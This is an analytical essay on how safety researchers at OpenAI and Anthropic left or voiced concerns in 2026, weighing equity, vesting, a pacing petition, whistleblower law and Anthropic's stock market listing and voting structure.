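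By the time of the restructuring, OpenAI had dissolved two teams that worked on long-term risk: Superalignment in May 2024 and Rosie Campbell's team at the end of that year. Miles Brundage, who led policy research, and Steven Adler, who studied risks from models' capabilities, also left in 2024. They founded a nonprofit that presses AI labs to meet high safety standards, according to 莊 in *OpenAI再失一名元老！首席未來學家月底離職、服務逾9年、敢跟馬斯克拍桌*. Andrea Vallone, who worked on how ChatGPT should respond to users in emotional distress, left in late 2025 and joined Leike's team at Anthropic. All three continued to work on safety elsewhere, which suggests they still cared about it but does not show why they left OpenAI.

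In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported. OpenAI had created the team in September 2024 to promote the company's mission, and it has now moved the seven employees to other teams. It called this a "routine reorganisation" (Panda, 2026, *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*). Mission Alignment was the third team of this kind that the company had closed in under two years. Given its size and role, the team may have had little say over any model, so dissolving it did not necessarily make OpenAI's products less safe.

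The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist, a role studying how AI would affect society. In July he announced that he would leave on the 24th, after about nine years at OpenAI. He said that he had no particular reason, had been thinking about it for a long time, and could also work towards safe AGI from outside a leading lab. *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (吕, 2026) claims that the February change had moved him to a nominal post and removed his power to review products before launch. None of the other reports confirms that he had that power.

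Achiam's stake in OpenAI was large enough for him to afford to leave, and it gave him a reason to leave politely. Even if his explanation was sincere, it matters for retention, because he no longer thought he had to be at a leading lab to make a difference. He did not name a new employer.

In the same month, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff that he was leaving. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) cites WIRED's report that OpenAI was merging its safety and research teams. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, temporarily replaced Heidecke.

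Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote in a memo that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He told WIRED that the merger would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. He may well be right, because a team that sees a model only shortly before its release can do little except ask for a delay. Glaese also came from alignment research, but she is now responsible for both advancing the models and keeping them safe, and may have to choose between the two when a deadline approaches. The report does not give Heidecke's reasons for leaving or his next job.

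Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports two more departures that summer. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left by mid-August after less than a year. A source told Axios that the company's wider leadership changes were an overdue clearing out of underperformers. The source was describing executives in general, and the article does not name any of the safety staff as underperformers.

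### Whether the new form helped OpenAI keep people

*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes Heidecke's resignation as part of a long series of safety departures. People outside safety were also leaving, so the series alone does not show that safety staff left at an unusually high rate. Together, Fortune and Axios name 11 senior people who left or announced their departure between April and August 2026. Four of them worked on safety, ethics or the mission. The other seven included the heads of revenue, applications and the video app Sora.

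Whether four departures is a lot depends on how many senior staff OpenAI had in these areas. If it was 10 of 60, then 40 percent of those 10 left, compared with 14 percent of the other 50. If it was 20 of 55, the rate was 20 percent in both groups. OpenAI has not published these headcounts. Journalists are also more likely to report the resignation of a head of safety than that of someone equally senior in finance.

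Comparing departure rates before and after the restructuring also does little to show whether the foundation's new powers affect retention. Fortune (2024) published Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of how many AGI safety staff had left by August 2024, but nobody has published a similar count for the restructured company. Even if the rate had fallen, the rising share price and the prospect of a listing could explain the drop just as well as the foundation's new powers. If it had risen, staff might have left because they had more wealth and better offers.

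The end of the vesting cliff explains little of what happened to senior safety staff. Achiam had been at OpenAI for about nine years and Heidecke for about five, so both were past any cliff. Bakalar is the exception, because a one-year cliff would have given her a reason to wait. However, her terms are not public, and the new rule may not have covered people hired before December 2025. Ending the cliff is more likely to matter for junior researchers, whose resignations rarely make the news.

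The restructuring therefore had no visible effect on the retention of safety staff. OpenAI closed safety teams and lost their leaders both before and after it. The foundation may still have real power, since its committee exists to stop dangerous releases, whereas the resignations followed decisions about who would do safety work and whom they would report to. A researcher may trust the committee to block a catastrophic model and still leave because her team no longer exists.

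## Resigning or signing: how safety staff acted on their concerns in 2026

Employees who think their company is going wrong can leave or object. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He argued that managers take an objection more seriously if the objector might resign, but that where leaving is easy, the people who care most leave first and few remain to object. He also argued that loyalty makes people object for longer before they leave.

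Unvested equity should encourage unhappy staff at AI labs to speak up rather than resign, but it can also discourage them from speaking up, because employees usually forfeit unvested shares whether they resign or are dismissed. If an employee's unvested shares are worth U and objecting has a probability q of getting her dismissed, she expects to lose qU by objecting. With $5 million unvested, that is $250,000 if q is 5 percent and $500 if q is 0.01 percent. The shares could therefore keep her quiet on subjects where objecting puts her job at risk, while making no difference on others.

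### Two resignations on 9 February

Mrinank Sharma's last day at Anthropic was 9 February 2026. He had led its Safeguards Research Team since the team began in 2025, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. The team studied how people might misuse AI, for example to make biological weapons. Sharma had joined about two years earlier, after his doctorate, because he wanted to contribute to AI safety.

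In his letter to colleagues, posted online in *Why I Left Anthropic*, mrinank wrote that he had achieved what he wanted to at the company and had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He said he had seen this in himself, in society and at Anthropic, where staff constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most.

Sharma gave no example of that pressure. In a footnote, he named two internal documents in which he had discussed it, but said confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing them. One was about strengthening the safety mission through transparency and accountability. He had evidently raised his concerns internally before resigning, but outsiders cannot tell what he proposed or how managers responded. He left 15 days before Anthropic's new safety policy dropped its pledge to pause, and he did not mention the pledge.

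He did not mention equity either. On a standard four-year schedule, he would have kept about half of his original grant. He had probably joined too late to sell any shares in the 2025 buyback, which required two years' service. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work and pointed out that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards, but it did not address his complaint.

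Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on the same Monday, the day the company began testing ads in ChatGPT, as Edwards reports in *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* (2026). She had spent two years there guiding safety policies and helping shape how OpenAI built and priced its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). Two days later, she explained her resignation in a New York Times essay.

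Hitzig accepted that models are expensive to run and that advertising can pay for them. She objected that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no ulterior motive, and that advertisers could exploit that record in ways nobody yet knows how to prevent. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* stresses that she did not expect OpenAI to keep its promises about advertising. OpenAI did not immediately reply to CNN. The reports don't give her shareholding.

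Hitzig and Sharma both had plans that did not depend on an AI lab. Hitzig, an economist and published poet, held a junior fellowship at Harvard, and Sharma hoped to study poetry.

In the same week, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, after she opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she called "absolutely false". It also said the dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but colleagues who found her account plausible had reason to raise their estimate of q. For someone with $5 million unvested, a rise in q from 1 to 3 percent increases the expected cost of objecting from $50,000 to $150,000.

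### Jacob Coxon leaves before his shares vest

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in early September that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry altogether, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining. That work makes models more capable, so he counts as safety-focused only if AI risk was his main reason for joining, which the reports do not establish.

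Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. According to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026), Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had, but believed they had to get to superintelligence first because no rival would be as careful. Huamani's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) notes that neither company immediately answered the Associated Press.

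In an interview with Axios, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He expected it to, because he believed a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He therefore resigned over a prediction, which is hard to check because Anthropic could behave well for another year without proving him wrong.

He had been at Anthropic for four months, and staff there must stay for six before any stock vests, so he left with none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. The size of his grant is not public, but a hypothetical grant of $4 million over four years would have given him $500,000 in stock if he had stayed two more months. By leaving when he did, he would have lost the $333,000 he had already worked for and the chance to earn the rest.

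Coxon acted eight weeks before he could have collected the shares, whereas someone who mainly wanted attention could have waited. His timing is better evidence of sincerity than anything known about Sharma or Hitzig, whose holdings are private, though it doesn't show that he is right about the danger.

He still holds equity in OpenAI, which complicates the claim that he had nothing to gain. If his warning turned people against Anthropic alone, his OpenAI shares might rise. But he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly, and if governments slowed the whole industry, those shares would probably fall. The equity may have mattered more because it made the loss of the Anthropic grant easier to bear.

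### A petition that the employers supported

Six weeks before he resigned, Coxon signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option to buy time if AI systems began to improve their successors faster than people could control. Nolan points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that they did not ask any company to slow down now.

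The petition had 1,134 signers from about a dozen employers on its first day, 28 July, according to akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison notes that the total had reached 1,324 by early August. The first signers included Dario Amodei, several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Joel Pobar, who had left Anthropic for Meta in 2025, also signed, so his move to a rival did not mean he had stopped worrying about the pace of AI.

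The table combines the launch-day list with Andrew Trask's estimates of the share of staff who had signed by that evening. Trask calculated the estimates from LinkedIn headcounts, and Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes them in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The last column is a rough count from the list.

| Employer | Signers at launch | Estimated share of staff | Signers who withheld their names |
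|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% | about 24% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% | about 18% |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% (of Google DeepMind) | about 35% |
| Meta | 62 | no estimate | about 18% |

Even at Anthropic, only one in ten employees signed on the first day. Many may not have seen the petition, and Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people. Still, the figures show how unusual November 2023 was, when 97 percent of OpenAI's staff took only days to sign a letter about whether their company would survive. The petition concerned a policy the government might adopt later.

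Many of the signers owned shares whose value depends on rapid progress in AI, yet they publicly supported a way to slow it, which is evidence against the idea that equity stops people from seeing the danger. But they chose the remedy that would cost shareholders least, because a slowdown that binds every lab would not change which labs are ahead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) treats what a lab would lose by slowing down alone as the central obstacle. Share ownership could therefore bias which solutions staff find reasonable, even if they see the risk clearly.

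A single signature also has almost no effect on the signer's wealth. Suppose that the petition raised the chance of a joint slowdown by one percentage point, and that a slowdown would cut the value of AI shares by 30 percent. A signer with $5 million in shares would then expect to lose $15,000 because of the petition as a whole, but only about $13 because of her own signature. Her signature is therefore evidence of what she believes, but little evidence of how much she would give up for it.

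The signers held different views. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the text played down the risk of extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that it was soft, but thought the organisers had balanced bluntness against signatures about as well as they could. The number of signatures therefore measures support for a mild request, though some signers wanted much more.

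### What a signature costs once the employer agrees

Anthropic publicly supported the petition and noted that its chief executive had signed. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work on such tools. Sam Altman had not signed at launch, but he told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that pacing was "in everyone's interest". An employee who signed was agreeing with her managers, so q was close to zero. Some people may have signed before they knew their company would endorse the text, though at Anthropic the chief executive's name would have reassured them.

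The petition is voice in Hirschman's sense, since he included appeals to a higher authority. But the signers appealed to Washington and asked nothing of their employers. A researcher could sign and continue training more capable models without contradicting herself. Signing also did not help her say that her own lab should delay a release, if she thought so.

Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, almost a quarter, withheld their names. Six of the 13 signers of the 2024 "right to warn" letter, which criticised the companies directly, also did so, according to The Hill. The 2026 list doesn't include reasons, but anonymous signers may have feared strangers online, a future employer or a change of mind among their company's leaders.

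Commenting publicly was riskier than only signing, because signers who commented used their own words instead of the agreed text. Seventy signers, or 6 percent, left a comment on the first day. Swante Scholz of Google wrote under his full name that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic who also gave her full name, described the industry's attempt to build machines smarter than people, without knowing how to control them, as "insane and suicidal".

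### Whether unvested equity silences staff

Most of Anthropic's signers probably held unvested shares, since few of its staff had worked there for four years. About 400 of the signers still gave their names, so unvested equity clearly does not stop everyone from speaking out on every subject.

Google's signers hid their names most often, even though Google staff can sell their shares as soon as they vest, so fear of losing locked-up equity was probably not the main reason for anonymity. Google was also not among the companies that Mowshowitz listed as endorsing the petition, so the employer's attitude may matter more than whether staff can sell their shares. But that can't be the whole explanation, because anonymity was more common at Anthropic, whose chief executive signed, than at OpenAI, whose chief executive did not.

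Two of Coxon's colleagues also voiced concerns in September. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him that people at the company believe AI could kill everyone. Hubinger put the chance above 10 percent within a decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, or making it reliably pursue what people intend. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

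They wrote this while Anthropic was preparing to list at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. If their posts had lowered the valuation by 0.1%, shareholders would have lost $2 billion, and a colleague with $5 million in shares would have lost $5,000. Other people would have borne almost all of the loss, which gives colleagues a reason to disapprove even when the speaker has little at stake. Nolan mentions no sign that Anthropic punished either man.

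However, Anthropic has warned of catastrophe since it began, and an employee can repeat that warning while accepting the company's argument for building AI anyway. Accusing a manager of skipping a test would be riskier, and neither man is reported to have criticised a particular decision of that kind. The evidence from 2026 therefore suggests that unvested equity does not prevent general warnings, but it leaves open whether equity deters staff from making specific accusations. Confidentiality agreements would also keep such accusations from the public. Sharma could not publish his documents even after he had left and had no unvested shares to protect.

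Coxon's behaviour before and after resigning fits both explanations. He signed a mild petition while employed and called both companies irresponsible after he left. By then he had lost his unvested shares, but he also no longer had to get on with his manager and colleagues.

### Whether only the rich or the newly hired can afford to speak

A second claim about equity is that people can speak freely only if they are already rich or their shares have not begun to vest. Coxon seems to fit this claim well, since he had no vested Anthropic stock and owned some OpenAI stock.

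A new hire has the most unvested equity to lose, but leaving is easier for her because most of that equity is pay for work she has not yet done, and another employer would pay her for that time. A new employer would find it harder to compensate a colleague whose older grant has multiplied in value. Coxon was leaving the industry, so he could not rely on another lab's pay.

At Anthropic the claim is also nearly impossible to refute. Staff who joined in the last six months have no vested shares, and most of those who joined earlier hold shares that have multiplied in value, at least on paper. Almost everyone fits one description or the other, whether they speak or stay silent. Testing the claim would require setting a threshold, such as $5 million in spendable wealth, and comparing how often people above and below it speak.

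There is at least one counterexample, Daniel Kokotajlo. He was neither newly hired nor rich apart from his shares when he left OpenAI in 2024, and he put most of his family's wealth at risk to remain free to criticise it. The petition's signers also included recruiters, account executives and a manager in user operations, who probably have smaller grants than senior researchers. They risked little by signing, so their signatures show only that people without great wealth will speak when the risk is small. Wealth surely makes risky criticism easier, but nobody knows how many people it enables to speak.

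### Departures that nobody hears about

All of this evidence comes from people who chose to make their concerns public. Newspapers cover a resignation when the person leaving posts a letter or gives an interview. Someone who resigns for the same reason but tells only her manager looks like any other departing employee, and someone who stays after losing faith in the company looks like evidence that its retention policy works.

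Press reports of resignations can suggest a false link between equity and leaving. Suppose that 20 disillusioned researchers resign from a lab. Ten own valuable vested shares and ten own none. Five of those without shares explain their resignations publicly, but only one of the shareholders does, because the others don't want to damage the company before they can sell. The press reports six resignations, five of them by people without shares. Readers could easily conclude that owning shares keeps disillusioned people from leaving, even though equal numbers of people with and without shares resigned.

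Comparisons between companies are also hard to interpret. Nolan observes that Anthropic had largely avoided the public criticism that departing researchers directed at OpenAI. Its staff may have been more content, but they may also have had more to lose from bad publicity, especially as a stock market listing approached. Sharma's polite letter could fit either explanation.

Attention also depends on chance and on how well people write. Sharma had not expected his letter to reach so many readers, and Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days. Readers remember these two cases much better than a resignation announced in one sentence, whatever the reason for it.

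The petition could help correct the problem. It recorded the names and employers, on a single date, of 867 people who supported a request based on the risks of AI. In July 2027 a researcher could check how many still work for the same company and compare them with colleagues in similar jobs who did not sign. This would count quiet exits as well as public ones, though it would miss the anonymous signers, who may have the most reason to leave quietly.

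### Legal protection and the shares at stake

Two of the demands that Engadget lists from the 2024 letter would protect employees' equity. A ban on non-disparagement agreements would protect vested shares, which until May 2024 OpenAI could threaten to cancel. A ban on retaliation would protect unvested shares, which employees lose if they are fired.

If a court would restore a fraction r of the unvested shares an employee loses through unlawful dismissal, her expected cost of objecting falls from qU to q(1 − r)U, where q is the chance of dismissal and U is the value of her unvested shares. With $5 million unvested, a 5 percent chance of dismissal and r at one half, the expected cost falls from $250,000 to $125,000. But lawsuits take years, and r may be low in practice if she has to settle early.

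California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, bars developers of the most capable models from retaliating against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them when they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company. The law would probably not have covered Coxon, who worked on pretraining and raised his concerns on X.

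Staff at listed companies have some further protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which forbids retaliation against those who report suspected fraud against shareholders. An employee could use it if she believed that her company had misled investors about its safety testing, but not if she thought that the company had described its plans honestly and objected only that they were reckless.

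Neither law compensates people who choose to resign, even on principle, so Coxon would have forfeited his Anthropic grant under both. A lab could fill this gap by letting staff who resign after formally raising a safety concern continue to vest for six months. That would have been worth $500,000 to someone in Coxon's position under the hypothetical $4 million grant, on top of any shares the lab let him keep for the months he had worked. But people who were leaving anyway would raise a concern first to keep vesting, so the lab would need someone independent to decide which concerns were genuine.

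## Anthropic's stock market listing of November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, less than three months after Jacob Coxon gave up his grant. The company had priced them at $83 the day before, above its earlier range of $70 to $78, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they opened at $111.50, briefly putting the company's value above $2 trillion. Staff now had a market price for their holdings and could sell them within limits. Anthropic also created voting shares for its founders and employees, and its founders promised to give away most of their wealth.

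### What staff own

Anthropic's prospectus reports 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 in September 2026. It also lists the holdings of the company's seven co-founders. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each had between 241 and 245 million shares at the end of September, worth about $20 billion at the listing price.

The figures for other employees are estimates. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, cites a New York Times calculation, based on the prospectus, that an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would now have, on average, about $66 million of stock once it vests. CNN reported estimates that about 600 employees had more than $100 million each and that 96 percent had more than $1 million. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports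 say*, gives a combined total of $232 billion.

That total is about $44 million per employee. But if it includes the founders, whose shares were worth $141 billion at $83 a share, everyone else has $91 billion, or about $17 million each. Most of them have far less than that average, because the 600 people in CNN's report would own at least $60 billion of the $91 billion, leaving an average of at most $6.6 million for the other 4,700 or so.

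The estimates almost certainly include unvested stock, because more than four in five employees joined after 2024 and many joined within the last few months. Someone hired in the summer of 2026 could be a millionaire on paper without owning any shares. The estimates therefore combine unvested shares, which employees would lose by leaving, with vested shares, which help them afford to leave.

Some staff had already sold shares in the 2025 buyback, which valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion and let each person sell up to $2 million. The company's value then rose about 24-fold, so the shares of someone who sold the maximum would have been worth up to $49 million at the listing, though somewhat less in practice because Anthropic had issued new shares. But the sale gave that person money to live on if they wanted to resign.

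A listed price also makes wealth much more visible, and staff can now see how news about the company affects the value of their shares. The shares closed at $88.30 on their second day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). An award worth $66 million at the listing price would have been worth about $89 million when trading opened and $70 million a day and a half later.

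### Why a higher price can make leaving harder

As Anthropic's value rose, vested and unvested shares gained value in the same proportion. Staff became richer, which makes it easier to forfeit a given sum, but the sum they would forfeit by leaving also grew.

A hypothetical employee has $0.5 million in savings and received $1 million in stock two years ago, half of which has vested. If the stock price had never moved, leaving would reduce her wealth from $1.5 million to $1 million, which under logarithmic utility is a loss of ln(1.5 / 1), or about 0.41. After a 66-fold rise, leaving would reduce her wealth from $66.5 million to $33.5 million, a loss of ln(66.5 / 33.5), or about 0.69. If she comes to think that the lab has abandoned its purpose, so that staying would lower her utility by 0.5, she would resign at the old price but stay at the new one.

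Further rises would hardly matter to her, because the loss cannot exceed ln 2 while half of her stock is unvested. Time matters much more. After about 29 months, with 60 percent of the grant vested, her loss from leaving would fall below 0.5, and after three years it would be 0.29. Many people hired in 2024 would reach that point during 2027, unless Anthropic gives them new grants. Those hired in 2022 or earlier have already fully vested their first grants.

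The calculation treats vested shares as if she could spend them, which will not be true for some time.

### When staff can sell

Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their shares on the first day. Mint reports that they can sell another 35 percent after the company publishes its first quarterly results. The founders cannot sell most of their stock for 365 days, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

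If these percentages apply to vested shares, the employee with $33 million vested could have sold $3.3 million on the first day and could sell about $11.6 million after the results, both before tax. The first sale alone would support most people for many years.

The table shows the share releases that Financial Express reported from the preliminary prospectus. The dates are counted from 18 November, when Anthropic set the price, and match the 15 December date in Gulf News. The offering grew afterwards, so the final share numbers differ slightly.

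| Release | Maximum number of shares |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 316 million |
| 15 December 2026 | 299 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 299 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 349 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 349 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 annual results | 1.7 billion |
| Five dates between 13 and 69 days after those results | 474 million each |
| Second full trading day after the first-quarter results, or 17 May 2027 if earlier | 3 billion |
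| Four dates between 34 and 76 days after the first-quarter results | 449 million each |
| Second full trading day after the second-quarter results | 562 million |

These limits cover outside investors as well as staff. Financial Express includes current and former employees among the holders in the first five releases, whereas Mint describes only two openings for staff. If Mint is right, 15 December matters little for retention, and the important date comes just after the annual results, which are probably what Mint calls the "first quarterly results".

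After those openings, most employees can sell only through a 10b5-1 plan, in which they fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US rules require at least 30 days between making the plan and the first sale, and Anthropic requires 60 for many of its staff. Most technology companies ask this only of senior executives. Because employees will choose different dates, resignations funded by share sales may be spread over many months instead of following a single release.

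The plans could also help staff judge the company. Teresa Greenip, a wealth adviser with clients at Anthropic, told Business Insider that executives could discuss sensitive information more freely with employees who can't trade on it at short notice. A safety researcher who hears more about the company's finances and plans can more easily notice if it has begun to put revenue ahead of its promises.

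### Early staff, newer staff and the share price

A source told Axios that Dario Amodei had doubts about newer employees' motives, but he sounded more confident in front of investors. A week before the listing, he told them that Anthropic had focused on hiring people "oriented toward the public benefit" and had turned down very talented candidates who did not fit its culture. His doubts and his account of hiring could both be right, since a company can reject many people and still hire more who come for the money as its shares rise. But he gave that account while selling stock, and investors had no way to check it.

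The newer staff also do different work. Weinberg reports that Anthropic has sought people with more typical technology backgrounds and business ambitions, and plans to hire more sales staff. A salesperson can sell Claude to banks without worrying about AI catastrophe. Average belief in the mission could therefore fall even if the safety teams stay as committed as before.

Money is less likely to have attracted the people who joined early. Anthropic had sales of only about $41 million in 2023. It was already worth about $4 billion that September, so its equity was worth something to a candidate, but nobody could have counted on a 66-fold gain. The concern about early staff is that wealth may change what they think, while later staff may have joined because of it.

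Nicholas Joseph, an early employee who is responsible for training Anthropic's models, kept warning about the technology as the listing approached. He signed the July petition on pacing AI, which Anthropic supported, and added that "a rapid acceleration in capabilities might be dangerous for society".

Anthropic's draft filing warned investors of decisions "that may conflict with short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests", Reuters reported in September. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the company might delay or abandon commercial opportunities for the sake of its mission. Employees bear the same risk. If a safety decision cut the share price by 20 percent, someone with $33 million in unvested stock would have $6.6 million less to lose by leaving, and rivals' offers would look better.

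A costly safety decision would also change who stays. Employees who care mainly about money would have less reason to remain, but those who care about the mission would have new evidence that the company takes it seriously. Anthropic might lose more people overall while the rest became more committed. A low resignation rate after such a decision would be reassuring, but a high one would not necessarily be bad for safety.

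### Who controls the company now

Public investors buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Amazon, Google and other business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits but almost no votes. Anthropic has given its real voting power to people and bodies whose special shares have no claim on profits.

The founders vote through a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters however much stock Anthropic issues. Founder LLC holds the share, and each of its seven members has one vote on how to use it. As Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, any four can decide. If no majority of founders agrees, the share's votes generally follow those of Class A holders.

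Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would keep its right to appoint directors. The Standard reports that Anthropic would also divide its board into three groups with three-year terms, a traditional defence against hostile takeovers.

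The trust still elects a majority of the board through a special share. According to the same Reuters report, Class F and Class A holders elect Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and a third director, who had not yet been named in September. Daniela Amodei's seat therefore does not count towards the trust's majority after the listing, which settles one of the doubts about that majority from earlier in the year.

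Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security, joined the trust in October (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). He filled the fourth of its five places. He can probably follow a technical dispute more easily than trustees from finance and public policy can, though his expertise is in physics, not AI.

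Founder control protects Anthropic from shareholders who want faster profits. But the company was still private when it gave up its pledge to pause, and Coxon expected rivals, not shareholders, to push it into cutting corners. The four founders' ability to outvote public shareholders therefore gives a researcher who shares his view little reason to trust the company more.

Anthropic has made it very hard for investors to control its decisions by voting, but they can still sell their shares. If investors sell because they think the founders are spending too much on safety, the share price falls. This makes the thousands of employees Anthropic pays in shares poorer, so pressure for profit can reach the founders through their own staff.

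### What the employees' shares do

Anthropic authorised another special class, Class E, for employees other than the co-founders. In its prospectus, Anthropic says these shares carry votes "only on certain limited matters". *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes those matters as "specified protections". A month before the filing, The Information had reported that employees would cast tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues, according to *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Reuters, 2026).

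If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees can overrule the trust together, neither group can do it alone, so staff who want to protect the trust could refuse to join the founders.

The employee vote is a safeguard for the trust if the founders could otherwise have overruled it by themselves, but Class E is a weakness if nobody could otherwise have overruled it, as Anthropic's certificate of early October implied.

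The vote could also prevent a repeat of November 2023, when OpenAI's staff had no vote and so threatened to leave together. Anthropic's employees could settle some disputes by voting, which Hirschman would call "voice", and would have less need to resign, which he would call "exit", whichever way the vote went.

### Mission or share price

Class E shares pay nothing, but most of the people voting them also own Class A shares or options. The board's trust-appointed majority might, for example, stop a product that would have raised the share price by 10 percent, and the founders might ask employees to help overrule the trust. An employee with $17 million in stock would gain $1.7 million if the trust were overruled.

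Her own vote is still unlikely to decide the matter. If each of 5,300 employees has one vote and opinion is evenly divided, the chance that hers is decisive is about

√(2 / (π × 5,300)) ≈ 0.011

or 1.1 percent. Voting for the override would then be worth about $19,000 to her. If one side is clearly ahead, it would be worth almost nothing, so she can afford to vote for what she thinks is right.

Money could still influence the result by affecting what she thinks is right. A person with $17 million in Anthropic stock has a motive to find the trustees' fears exaggerated, and she will hear the same view from colleagues with the same motive. Pressure from colleagues helped the 2023 letter at OpenAI gather signatures. A secret ballot would reduce that pressure but not the bias that comes from owning the stock.

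The distribution of votes also matters. If each employee had one vote, people hired since the end of 2024 would have more than four times as many votes as earlier employees. These newer employees have less stock on average, but a larger share of it is unvested, and Amodei's doubts concern this group. If votes depended on how much stock each person held, the early and richest employees would have more influence. They are more likely to have come for the mission, but they also have the most money at stake.

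Even a vote against the trust would not show that employees had voted out of greed. Many employees believe that a careful company has to stay at the front of the field, and they may know far more about a product than the trustees do, so they could sincerely conclude that the trustees had made a mistake. The result would be more informative if the employees' financial interest conflicted with their stated fears, for example if they upheld a delay that had already reduced the share price.

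### Pledges, matching and the Public Benefit Fund

Each of the seven founders has pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic equity. At the listing price, each pledge is worth about $16 billion, for a total of $113 billion, and each founder would keep about $4 billion. Founders normally lose votes when they give away shares, but at Anthropic the Class F share carries the votes, so a founder could give away 98 percent of their stock and still help control the company, as Lichtenberg notes.

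The founders have also encouraged employees to donate part of their stakes, and Anthropic matches the shares that employees pledge. Separately, the company has put 846.8 million Class N shares into its Public Benefit Fund. These shares make up about 5 percent of the company and were worth about $70 billion at $83 each.

A pledge changes an employee's private stake only if she can't take it back. In the following example, she owns $10 million in vested shares and has irrevocably pledged either none or half of them. The company is considering a safety measure that would reduce the share price by 20 percent. The last column assumes Anthropic adds one share for each share she pledges.

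| Loss if the price falls by 20 percent | No pledge | Half pledged, no match | Half pledged and matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| To her | $2 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| To the charities | $0 | $1 million | $2 million |
| Combined | $2 million | $2 million | $3 million |

The pledge halves her selfish reason to oppose the measure. But she presumably cares about the charities she chose, and the match doubles what they stand to lose. If p is the share of her stock that she pledges, m the number of shares Anthropic adds for each one, and w the value she places on a donated dollar compared with one of her own, her total interest in the share price, relative to having made no pledge, is

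(1 − p) + wp(1 + m)

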